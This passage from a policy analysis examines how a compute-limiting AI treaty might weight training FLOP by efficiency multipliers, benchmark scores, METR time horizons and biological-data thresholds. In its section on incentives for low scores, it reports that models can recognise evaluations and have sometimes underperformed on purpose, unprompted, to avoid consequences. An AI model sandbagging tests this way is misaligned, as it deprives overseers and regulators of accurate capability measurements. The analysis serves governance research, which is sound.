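The large figures are extrapolations, since the experiments reached only about 10¹⁷ FLOP and the estimate for 2023 is for a budget 100,000 times larger. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller or larger, with the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total would range from 485× to 35,860×. The total in the paper's first version was 6,930×. The group also found little published work on how to scale up LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the difference. The experiments support the claim that the weight rises with scale much better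 than they support any particular value for large runs.

### How the reference changes the rate of progress

When a method's advantage grows with scale, apparent progress can depend on the reference method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers, all trained by the same method. Their efficiency seems to rise by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but does not rise compared with ordinary transformers, because the paper assumes a constant gain of 2× from the experts. If a treaty used LSTMs as its reference, the weights on developers' computing power would keep rising as their models grew, even without new methods.

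The statistical studies could not easily have detected this, because most of them assume the same saving at every scale. In their 2025 benchmark study, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that better methods might instead raise the return to each increase in compute, but they leave the question to future work.

Scale dependence might make a cap on compute more effective than past rates of progress suggest. If most of the gains came from using more compute with methods that work better at scale, progress under a fixed cap should be slower. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, draws this conclusion and sees less need for bans on algorithmic research. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected growing budgets. Under a lasting limit on compute, they might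 look for methods that work well in small runs, as university laboratories already do.

### Multipliers that rise and fall

A constant 2× multiplier for mixture-of-experts models is probably wrong. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, trained more than 300 models and found that the compute saving grows with the compute budget. They predicted a saving of more than 7× at 10²² FLOP for a design that uses about 3% of its experts at a time. To test this, they trained a model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of which are active for each token. It slightly outperformed an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens, with about a seventh of the compute.

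The saving also depends on the design. Models did better as the share of active experts fell, down to the lowest share tested, 0.8%, and did worse when experts were too large or too small. A treaty entry for "mixture of experts" would therefore cover a family of methods, much as the entry for HCFC-235 covers nine isomers, and each method would need a weight that varied with the budget. Theorists have not settled how general the effect is. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same slope as for ordinary models when it measures size by active parameters, and describes conditions in which extra experts mainly provide a fixed advantage.

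Some multipliers shrink as models grow. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten optimisers, the rules that update a model's parameters during training. AdamW needed 1.4 times as much compute as the best optimiser for models of 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as much at 1.2 billion. Proponents of alternatives to AdamW had reported ratios of up to 2, partly because they had tuned AdamW less carefully than their own methods. A treaty would therefore have to specify how well to tune the reference optimiser. Forethought also cites a paper in which filtering the training text helps in small runs but becomes harmful in very large ones, so its weight would be above one in the small runs and below one in the very large ones.

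### Gains after pre-training

All these experiments compared models at the end of pre-training. Developers improve models in other ways after that, often cheaply. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) expresses each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the efficiency multiplier for that improvement alone. The study compared published results instead of running new experiments, so many of its figures are lower bounds, such as when a small model with an enhancement beat a much larger one without it.

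| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and maths; none in translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | Up to 10× |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200× |
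| Fine-tuning on explanations by a larger model | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on human instructions and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

These results are now mainly of historical interest, since developers build most of these techniques into their models. They still show that a single number can describe a gain poorly. The last technique in the table would have a weight of 3,900 or 1, depending on the test. The gain can also depend on the model's size, as step-by-step prompting usually helped larger models more. Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for some agents, which carry out long tasks with tools and memory, because the bare model could not do the task at all.

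Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, produced a larger and more general gain. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much pre-training compute to match o1, its probable successor with reasoning training, on a set of difficult science questions. Other pairs of models and tests gave results between 1× and 100×, with a central estimate of 10×. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute.

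Epoch AI compared two Claude models and attributed about half of that gain to the reasoning training and half to the longer thinking when the model answers. Extended thinking made the newer model's answers 10 to 20 times longer. The gain was also four times as high on a mathematics test as on the science questions, and about a tenth of the benchmarks with comparable models showed essentially no gain from reasoning. The pairings of models are partly guesswork, and the method ignores other improvements developers made at the same time.

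Reinforcement learning creates a further difficulty, because its results level off. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits them with an S-shaped curve:

score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, M is the amount that achieves half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. Suppose a reference method starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and has a B of 1. It needs 3 times M to score 50% and 19 times M to score 58%. It can never score 61%, so a new method that did would have an infinite weight. Ceilings differed between methods in the paper's experiments. But the early part of a 100,000-GPU-hour run predicted its result well, so a regulator might be able to estimate a score before training finished.

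The best share of total compute to spend on reinforcement learning also seems to change with scale. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), it rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million. A reference method would need a rule for setting this share too. Developers already divide compute in very different ways. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI put more post-training into a smaller model.

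### Why a weight can rise after the count

Suppose a country trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and reports it at a weight of 1. A year later, a developer uses another 1% of that compute to fine-tune the model and obtains a compute-equivalent gain of 10. Effective compute is now about 10²⁶ FLOP, although the raw count has barely changed. The damage a tonne of CFC-11 does to the ozone layer, by contrast, does not increase when someone finds a new use for it.

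The gain may need no further training, because users can write better prompts, connect the model to new tools or let it think for longer. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some models now keep improving when they use far more compute on a task than they did on any one task in training. A test that limits thinking time would underestimate what such a model can do with more compute.

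Distillation is another source of later gains. If a much stronger model appears next year, developers could use it as a teacher, fine-tuning an older student model on its answers after a regulator has already counted the student's compute. Distillation also makes it hard to say which model's compute produced the result. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek partly distilled its V3 model from a version of its reasoning model R1, which it had built on the earlier V2.5. DeepSeek then built the released R1 on V3. If a treaty added the teacher's compute to the student's, so that distilled models no longer looked unusually efficient, it could count some of the same operations several times.

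Raising a model's weight afterwards could put a country over its limit with a model it had already trained, much as a higher ODP for CFC-113 would have put some countries in breach without any new production. The country might not be responsible for the increase, because anyone with modest resources can fine-tune a model whose parameters have been published. Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, with precautions starting below the level of capability considered dangerous. A treaty could similarly add a margin to each weight at the start, but past gains range from nothing to thousands, so they are little help in deciding how large the margin should be.

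### Whether a fixed convention would be enough

ODPs also depend on conventions, such as the choice of CFC-11 as the reference and the period over which damage is counted. Parties could use them without thinking them perfect. Drafters of AI rules could likewise name a published training recipe, a text collection and a budget, and define every weight by them. Researchers already do this on a small scale. To compare ways of using scarce data, *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) chooses a reference method, fits a curve to its losses, and calculates how much data that method would need to match each alternative. It also warns that the result depends strongly on the reference.

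A recent reference would remove much of the problem. The modern transformer has a measured multiplier of 1.33 relative to the retro transformer, and their slopes are nearly the same. The published curves imply a multiplier of only about 2 even at 10²² FLOP, though rounding makes that figure rough. The treaty's own error between CFC-12 and CFC-113 reached 39%, which suggests that errors of this size are tolerable. So a fixed convention might well be enough for small refinements to pre-training.

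A fixed weight would work less well for a new architecture. If drafters in 2017 had based the transformer's weight on a run of 10²² FLOP, it would be about 15 times too low for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming the slopes hold. The treaty could instead use a formula that raised the weight with the size of the run. Someone would still have to estimate the slope from small experiments, and a modest error in it would change the weight of the largest runs severalfold.

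The choice of reference also matters more for AI models than for ozone-depleting chemicals, because it changes the ratios between models. Using CFC-12 instead of CFC-11 as the reference would change every ODP by the same factor and leave the ratios between chemicals the same. Suppose one AI model's loss is 10% closer than another's to the unavoidable 1.9. The better model has 4.8 times as much effective compute as the other using the LSTM's slope, but only 3.1 times as much using the modern transformer's. The choice of reference would therefore change how much more one country's run counted than another's, even if the treaty set each country's limit as a percentage of its own past total.

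A cap would also make the weights hard to verify by experiment. To measure a multiplier of 10 for a run at a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, researchers would have to train the reference method with 10²⁶ FLOP, which the treaty would forbid. The treaty could exempt such tests, but they would be very expensive and would produce a powerful model. In practice, regulators would have to extrapolate from smaller runs, where methods like Chinchilla scaling can appear to give no benefit.

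For finished models, the convention would need to specify the tests, the permitted tools, the amount of thinking per answer and the measurement date, so that two regulators following it could arrive at the same number. But the number would describe the model only as people could use it on that date, so the treaty would need either regular retesting or separate limits on post-training and run-time compute.

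## Benchmark data: weighting compute by capability scores

Anyone with access to a model can test it, even if the developer keeps its training methods secret. A regulator who weighted compute by test results would not have to learn how each laboratory trains its models, which is the hardest part of setting an efficiency multiplier. Test results also reflect gains from cleaner data, distillation and post-training, which a table of techniques would mostly miss. The regulator could repeat the tests whenever someone found a way to make an old model more capable.

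Developers guard their methods closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an investigation into how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because the evidence could have helped competitors, but METR could still publish its main conclusions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that these include an estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that Anthropic's progress on a public index of capability had also about doubled. Anthropic was therefore much more willing to let outsiders report how fast its models were improving than why.

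### From many tests to one score

That index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. The method comes from the 2025 benchmark study by Ho and colleagues and resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. Its equation is

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. If a model's capability equals the difficulty, its expected score is 50%. A stronger model should score higher, up to 100%.

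Ho and colleagues fitted C, D and α to 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, looking for the values that best reproduced all the scores together. Two models can be compared even if they weren't run on all the same benchmarks. If an old model has scores on an easy benchmark and a medium one, and a new model has scores on the medium benchmark and a hard one, the medium benchmark links them.

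The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models. In an example from Epoch AI, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper one. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

A single number describes models fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the equation explained 81% of the variation in scores on average. Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern, though. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. An index with more programming tests would therefore give Anthropic's models a higher score. Ho and colleagues also note that splitting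 one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence, because the method uses each benchmark's average score rather than individual answers. If a higher score meant a heavier weight, countries would probably argue about the list of tests as hard as they argued about the list of chemicals in 1987.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis chooses its mix more deliberately. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes indexes for fields such as law, health care and finance that weight each capability by how often people need it in that field. A treaty would instead have to weight each capability by the harm it could do, and the frequency of a task in legal or financial work is a poor measure of that.

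### Where the scale puts zero

A chemical with an ODP of zero destroys no ozone, so a treaty can sensibly count a tonne of halon-1301 as ten tonnes of CFC-11. The ECI has no such zero because the equation uses only the difference between C and D. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged.

Ho and colleagues set the zero of their scale at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common sense, but any other zero would have fitted the data equally well. On their scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The table shows how the ratio of these scores changes when the zero moves.

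| Position of zero | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Weight of GPT-5 relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten units below WinoGrande's difficulty | 11.60 | 12.65 | 1.09 |
| WinoGrande's difficulty | 1.60 | 2.65 | 1.66 |
| The capability of Claude 2.0 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 6.25 |

If a treaty multiplied FLOP by these scores, the same GPT-5 training run could count as anything from 9% more than an equal-sized GPT-4 run to more than six times as much. If zero were set at GPT-4's capability, Claude 2.0 would have a negative weight, and a country could reduce its total by training more models like it.

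The two published scales already give different ratios between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the ECI, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, a ratio of 1.15. In the 2025 study, the ratio is 1.35 or 1.46, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says the plan is to keep those two anchors as new benchmarks are added, which keeps the scale steady but does not make its zero meaningful.

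An average of percentages does have a zero, since a model can get every question wrong, but the ratios between models' scores depend on how hard the questions are. Two models that score 40% and 80% on one set of tests might score 5% and 40% on a harder set, which would raise the stronger model's relative weight from 2 to 8.

Differences between ECI-type scores are more useful than ratios. With k, the 2025 study's figure for the gain from compute, a difference between two models converts into a ratio of effective compute:

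ratio = e raised to the power of (C₁ − C₂) ÷ k

Moving the scale's zero leaves the gap between two scores unchanged, and stretching the scale multiplies the gap and k by the same factor, so neither affects the ratio. With the average k of 0.168, the gap of 1.05 between GPT-4 and GPT-5 corresponds to a ratio of about 520. But the ratio depends heavily on k, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 among the three Llama families, so it could be anywhere from 190 to 6,300. A treaty would have to use this ratio in place of a FLOP count, because the ratio already reflects the compute that each model used.

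### Time horizons as weights

METR's time horizon, the length in human working time of the tasks that a model completes half the time, has a real zero and a familiar unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that METR pays skilled professionals to time most of them. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which in a simplified form is

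chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵝ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. A two-hour horizon is twice as long as a one-hour horizon, whatever unit METR uses.

A model with twice the time horizon is not necessarily twice as capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but a weight proportional to the horizon would rise tenfold in both cases.

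A treaty would also have to choose a success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but about 70 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of roughly 0.6. If another model had a steeper curve, the two models' horizons could be far apart at one success rate and close together at the other.

Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores track the logarithm of METR's horizons well, and they give a formula for converting one to the other. The formula gives a horizon of 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and 181 minutes for GPT-5, about 48 times as long. GPT-5's raw score was 1.66 times GPT-4's, and its effective compute was about 520 times GPT-4's. The estimated gap between the two models therefore varies by a factor of several hundred across three reasonable uses of the same test data.

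### One revision and its effect

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, corrected or removed some old ones, and moved its tests to different software. It had published its first figure for GPT-5 less than six months earlier. The table gives METR's old and new horizons for five models, and the weights they would imply if the March 2023 version of GPT-4 were given a weight of 1.

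| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | 10 | 17 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 17 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 26 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 54 | 91 |

Suppose a country had a limit of 2.6 × 10²⁶ weighted FLOP and used all of it to train a model like GPT-5 with 10²⁵ FLOP. After the revision, the same run would count as 6.1 × 10²⁶ weighted FLOP, more than twice the limit. Using an old, weak model as the reference makes this worse, because a two-minute change in GPT-4's horizon alters the weight of every other model by half.

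Using a recent reference model would help only partly. Rival companies released Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 within about four months of each other. An operation used on Opus 4.5 is worth 2.1 operations used on GPT-5 under the old figures and 1.5 under the new ones. The old value is about 40% higher, a difference close to the ozone treaty's largest error between CFC-12 and CFC-113.

METR did not regard the old figures as mistaken. The new ones mostly fall within the old confidence intervals, such as 68 to 281 minutes for GPT-5. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The measured rate of progress also changed, with horizons since 2023 doubling every 165 days on the old tasks and every 131 days on the new ones.

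The seven models for which METR lists both figures kept the same order. An index that is too unstable to serve as a multiplier may therefore still be good enough to decide which models are above a threshold. Thresholds are harder to apply to models with similar scores, though. In the 2025 study, the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress, so a small change in the tests could easily reorder them.

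METR made another correction in March 2026 after finding a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The mistake had raised the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0.

### When the tests run out

Benchmarks tend to become too easy within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) introduced a much harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, because models were scoring above 90% on popular benchmarks. In March 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 19% on it. By mid-2026 the leading model had reached about 53%, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*.

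Near the top of a test, small differences in score have large effects on an index. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, the difference between 50% and 51% corresponds to 0.2 ECI points, while the difference between 98% and 99% corresponds to 3.3 points, a sixth of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. A few errors in the answer key could produce a gap of that size. Partly to avoid this problem, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. A regulator might therefore have to wait for harder tests before it could score an exceptionally strong model.

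METR has already run into this problem. By February 2026 it considered even its enlarged set of tasks nearly saturated (METR, 2026), and it now warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The human times are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take at least eight hours and estimated the rest.

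In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". They added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one task asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Software can't easily mark such tasks, so a treaty that included them would need human judges whom all parties trusted. Without them, the treaty would measure the abilities that developers find easiest to train.

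Epoch AI found a similar gap on its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

### Leaked questions and different tools

Models can also score well because they have seen the questions in training. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR (2026) recalculated its time horizons without them, most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that the model is good at the kind of optimisation problem found in five of these tasks, and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can matter. Whatever the cause, the weight would depend on whether the regulator included the 34 public tasks.

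Secret tests would reduce the risk of leaks. *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation, describes an internal version of the ECI that Anthropic built with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Its scores can't be directly compared with public ECI scores, because too few results connect the two sets. Rival states would also find secret tests hard to accept, because each would want to see the questions before accepting the result. Even without a leak, developers can tune their models to tests of a known type, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that they may run benchmarks regularly throughout development.

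Scores also vary with the scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. Before adopting its new system, METR ran five models on the same tasks with both the old system and the new one. The time horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes to 78, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. Sonnet's horizon was 1.3 times as long as o3's with the old system and 2.1 times as long with the new one. Much of this could be chance, but o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better with the old system. Epoch AI lists like-for-like testing among the things its index still needs. A treaty could require one standard scaffold, but this would underrate any model that works better with another.

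### One try or every try

The weight also depends on how consistently a model has to succeed. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model got credit only for answering every variant in a group correctly on repeated tries, the same five scored 80.5% to 92.4%, with an average of 86%.

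The benchmark concentrates on models' weak spots rather than on typical questions, because the researchers kept an initial question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Still, models with almost equal scores on one measure can differ noticeably on another. Two models that score 98% and 96% on single tries would have weights 2% apart, but their consistency scores of 92.4% and 80.5% would put the weights 15% apart.

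The better measure depends on the danger. Someone who uses a model to look for a weakness in a computer system can try many times and needs only one success, so a regulator should look at the best result in several attempts. All five leading models reached 100% on that measure. Consistency matters more for a system that runs a power grid or a bank's payments with little supervision. In that role, however, a less reliable model may be more dangerous, and a weight that rose with reliability would make the less reliable model look safer.

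### The reward for a low score

Companies now want high benchmark scores because customers compare them. A treaty that multiplied compute by capability would give companies a reason to want low scores, at least during inspections. Measuring ozone depletion never had this problem, because a sample of CFC-11 contains the same amount of chlorine regardless of who pays for the analysis.

A developer could lower a model's score simply by recommending a poor scaffold, limiting the model's thinking time, or leaving certain subjects out of post-training until the test was over. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the horizons of the leading models in 2025 depended on 14 tasks of one to four hours, whose topics were public. It warns that companies could train for those topics to raise their scores. A company that wanted a lower score could equally well avoid them.

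With METR's curve, better performance can even lower a model's weight. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model had actually failed a few very easy tasks, which flattened the fitted curve and lengthened the horizon. A developer could therefore reduce its model's weight by a quarter by fixing mistakes on very easy tasks.

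The model may also behave differently in a test. Developers and outside researchers have found that advanced models can often distinguish an evaluation from ordinary use, and sometimes mention it in their written reasoning. Researchers have used instructions or fine-tuning to make models fail questions on a chosen subject while performing normally on others. Some models have also underperformed without being instructed to, after reading that a high score would have consequences they were trying to avoid. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily underperform on it, and nobody has good figures for how often models do so in ordinary evaluations. But a treaty would give developers a reason to encourage underperformance, or at least not to look for it.

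Small reductions in score would be hard to catch. Ho and colleagues checked for the opposite problem, inflated scores, by comparing benchmarks whose results AI companies publish with benchmarks whose results they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps of similar size, so the difference could be chance. With a k of 0.168, a gap of 0.12 units corresponds to a factor of two in effective compute. A developer who lowered a model's score by that much could make its training run look half as large, and this kind of comparison would probably not reveal it.

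Inspectors could respond by trying to get the best performance themselves. METR already chooses a scaffold for each model on a separate set of practice tasks, checks whether the model had enough room to think, and has people review suspicious runs. This usually takes at least one to two weeks per model. To find abilities that a developer had deliberately hidden, inspectors would probably also need to fine-tune the model, and perhaps to see how the developer had trained it. That would bring back much of the disclosure that capability scores were supposed to avoid.

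## Biological-risk evidence: lower compute thresholds for some models

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 came close to giving biological data its own weight. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Commerce Department to require reports on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained on "primarily biological sequence data" (strings of letters that stand for DNA, RNA or proteins).

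Dividing the general threshold by the biological one gives an implied weight of 1,000. But the order did not add training runs together. A company could have trained fifty biological models with 9 × 10²² operations each and reported none of them, whereas a treaty that summed them at a weight of 1,000 would have counted 4.5 × 10²⁷ weighted operations.

### Where the thousand came from

Section 4.2 gives no reason for the lower threshold. It set both thresholds to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better ones. Another part of the order commissioned a study of the risks from models trained on biological data, so the order set the lower threshold before the study that might have justified it.

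The size of training runs at the time most likely explains the thousandfold gap between the two thresholds. When the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024), it noted that the order's general threshold was above all or virtually all models in use. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* puts the leading biological models of the period at 10²² FLOP or more, with over a dozen within a factor of ten of the 10²³ threshold. Each threshold was therefore near the top of the compute range for its kind of model. If the drafters chose them on that basis, the gap reflects the smaller size of biological training runs rather than a greater danger per operation.

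The bureau's proposal kept the 10²⁶ threshold and left biological models to "a separate survey". The proposal cited the order as part of its legal authority, and President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts.

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated on 16 November, lists no replacement. Congress has passed no law giving agencies broad authority over AI, in biology or elsewhere. A White House policy from July restricts dangerous experiments on pathogens, but it does not prohibit purely computational work, including building models, unless a country or other entity of concern is involved. Another, from 5 November, requires scientists with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. It places duties on suppliers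 and their customers, but not necessarily on model developers. US policy on biological risk now focuses on the steps that turn a computer design into a physical organism.

### How large biological models are

The largest model in Epoch AI's earlier data was xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that gives 6 × 10²³ FLOP, six times the biological threshold. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Few of their developers report enough to estimate compute, but the available estimates range from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP.

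| Training run | FLOP | Count at a weight of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest in the newer survey | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁰ |
| A typical leading model of 2022–23 | 10²² | 10²⁵ |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10²³ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| Largest biology-specific runs in the newer survey | 10²⁴ | 10²⁷ |

The largest biological training runs use about a hundredth as much compute as those of frontier general models. At a weight of 1,000, one such run would count as ten frontier runs and reach the 10²⁷ limit that Aguirre proposes. A much smaller tool, trained with 10²⁰ FLOP, would need a weight of a million to reach even the order's general threshold.

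Small models can be at least as worrying as larger ones. According to Epoch AI, specialised protein models, the category that includes AlphaFold, use about a tenth as much compute as the top protein language models. About one in five of the models in the newer survey are fine-tuned versions of existing ones, including 58 built on one family, ESM-2. Fine-tuning would add very little to a count of new operations.

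The training compute of biological models has also grown less steadily than that of language models. Epoch AI's earlier analysis found that it rose 8- to 10-fold a year over six years. Villalobos and Atanasov used a larger dataset in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* and found rapid growth from 2017 to 2021, followed by a marked slowdown.

### Whether compute predicts the hazard

More compute does seem to increase general biological ability. xTrimoPGLM-100B outperformed the smaller ESM2-15B on most benchmark tasks, and Epoch AI's earlier analysis concludes that protein language models have benefited greatly from scale. But the Epoch AI survey finds that data availability and quality limit the field more than compute does, and suggests that compute may matter even less for abilities relevant to misuse.

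Other researchers also doubt that compute is the right measure. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) lists four main obstacles to regulation, one of which is that compute restrictions are ineffective for such small models. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes compute thresholds as impractical for these tools. Black, Webster and colleagues (2026) link a model's abilities, including those that raise biosecurity concerns, to the type of data it was trained on.

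The most relevant survey for a risk weight is the Global Risk Index from RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Zakaria's RAND presentation *Global Risk Index* (2026) describes biological design tools as a different kind of threat from language models. According to *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, the index rates tools by their misuse-relevant capability, maturity and availability, but not by training compute. A tool's availability can change overnight, without further training, if its developer publishes the model's parameters. The index also omits the names of the specific tools assessed in its final stage, which is sensible for security but prevents outsiders from comparing the ratings with training compute. RAND is now developing a successor, described in its *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological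 Tools*.

Compute and hazard may still be related despite this evidence. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* says that researchers still lack basic measurements of what biological models can do. Without them, nobody can calculate whether the right weight is 1,000, 10 or 1. Even good measurements of a model would miss part of the risk, because someone still has to physically make and test a design, and the Congressional Research Service notes that many designs may not be viable.

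### What developers leave out of the training data

Developers can change what a model learns with little effect on the operation count. About 2% of the sequences in UniProtKB, a widely used protein database, come from viruses, so leaving them all out would shorten a pass through it by roughly 2%. Evo 2, a genome model, and the open version of ESM3, a protein model, were trained without certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences. Under the 2023 order, such a model would have faced the same 10²³-operation threshold as one trained on everything, so the exclusion would not have lowered its implied weight.

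In a recent example from computer security, the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, and the score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, though removing the material need not have changed the amount of training compute much. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33%, so the filtered model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over it. A model can evidently acquire much of a dangerous skill from material that nobody would think to remove, at least in a field as close to ordinary programming as hacking.

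A treaty could offer a lower weight to developers who exclude dangerous data from training, but the lower weight might not stay justified. Epoch AI warns that if a developer shares a model's parameters, others can fine-tune it on the missing data and restore the dangerous ability. Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

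### What counts as mainly biological

Section 4.2 does not define "primarily". If it means more than half, a developer could avoid the lower threshold by adding other data. Suppose a laboratory plans a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on a mixture that is 60% biological sequences. Adding ordinary text until the biological share is 49% raises the compute to about 1.22 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At a weight of 1,000 for mainly biological models, the run's weighted compute falls from 10²⁷ to 1.22 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 800-fold, although the model trains on the same biological sequences. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* also warns that the definition would be easy to manipulate.

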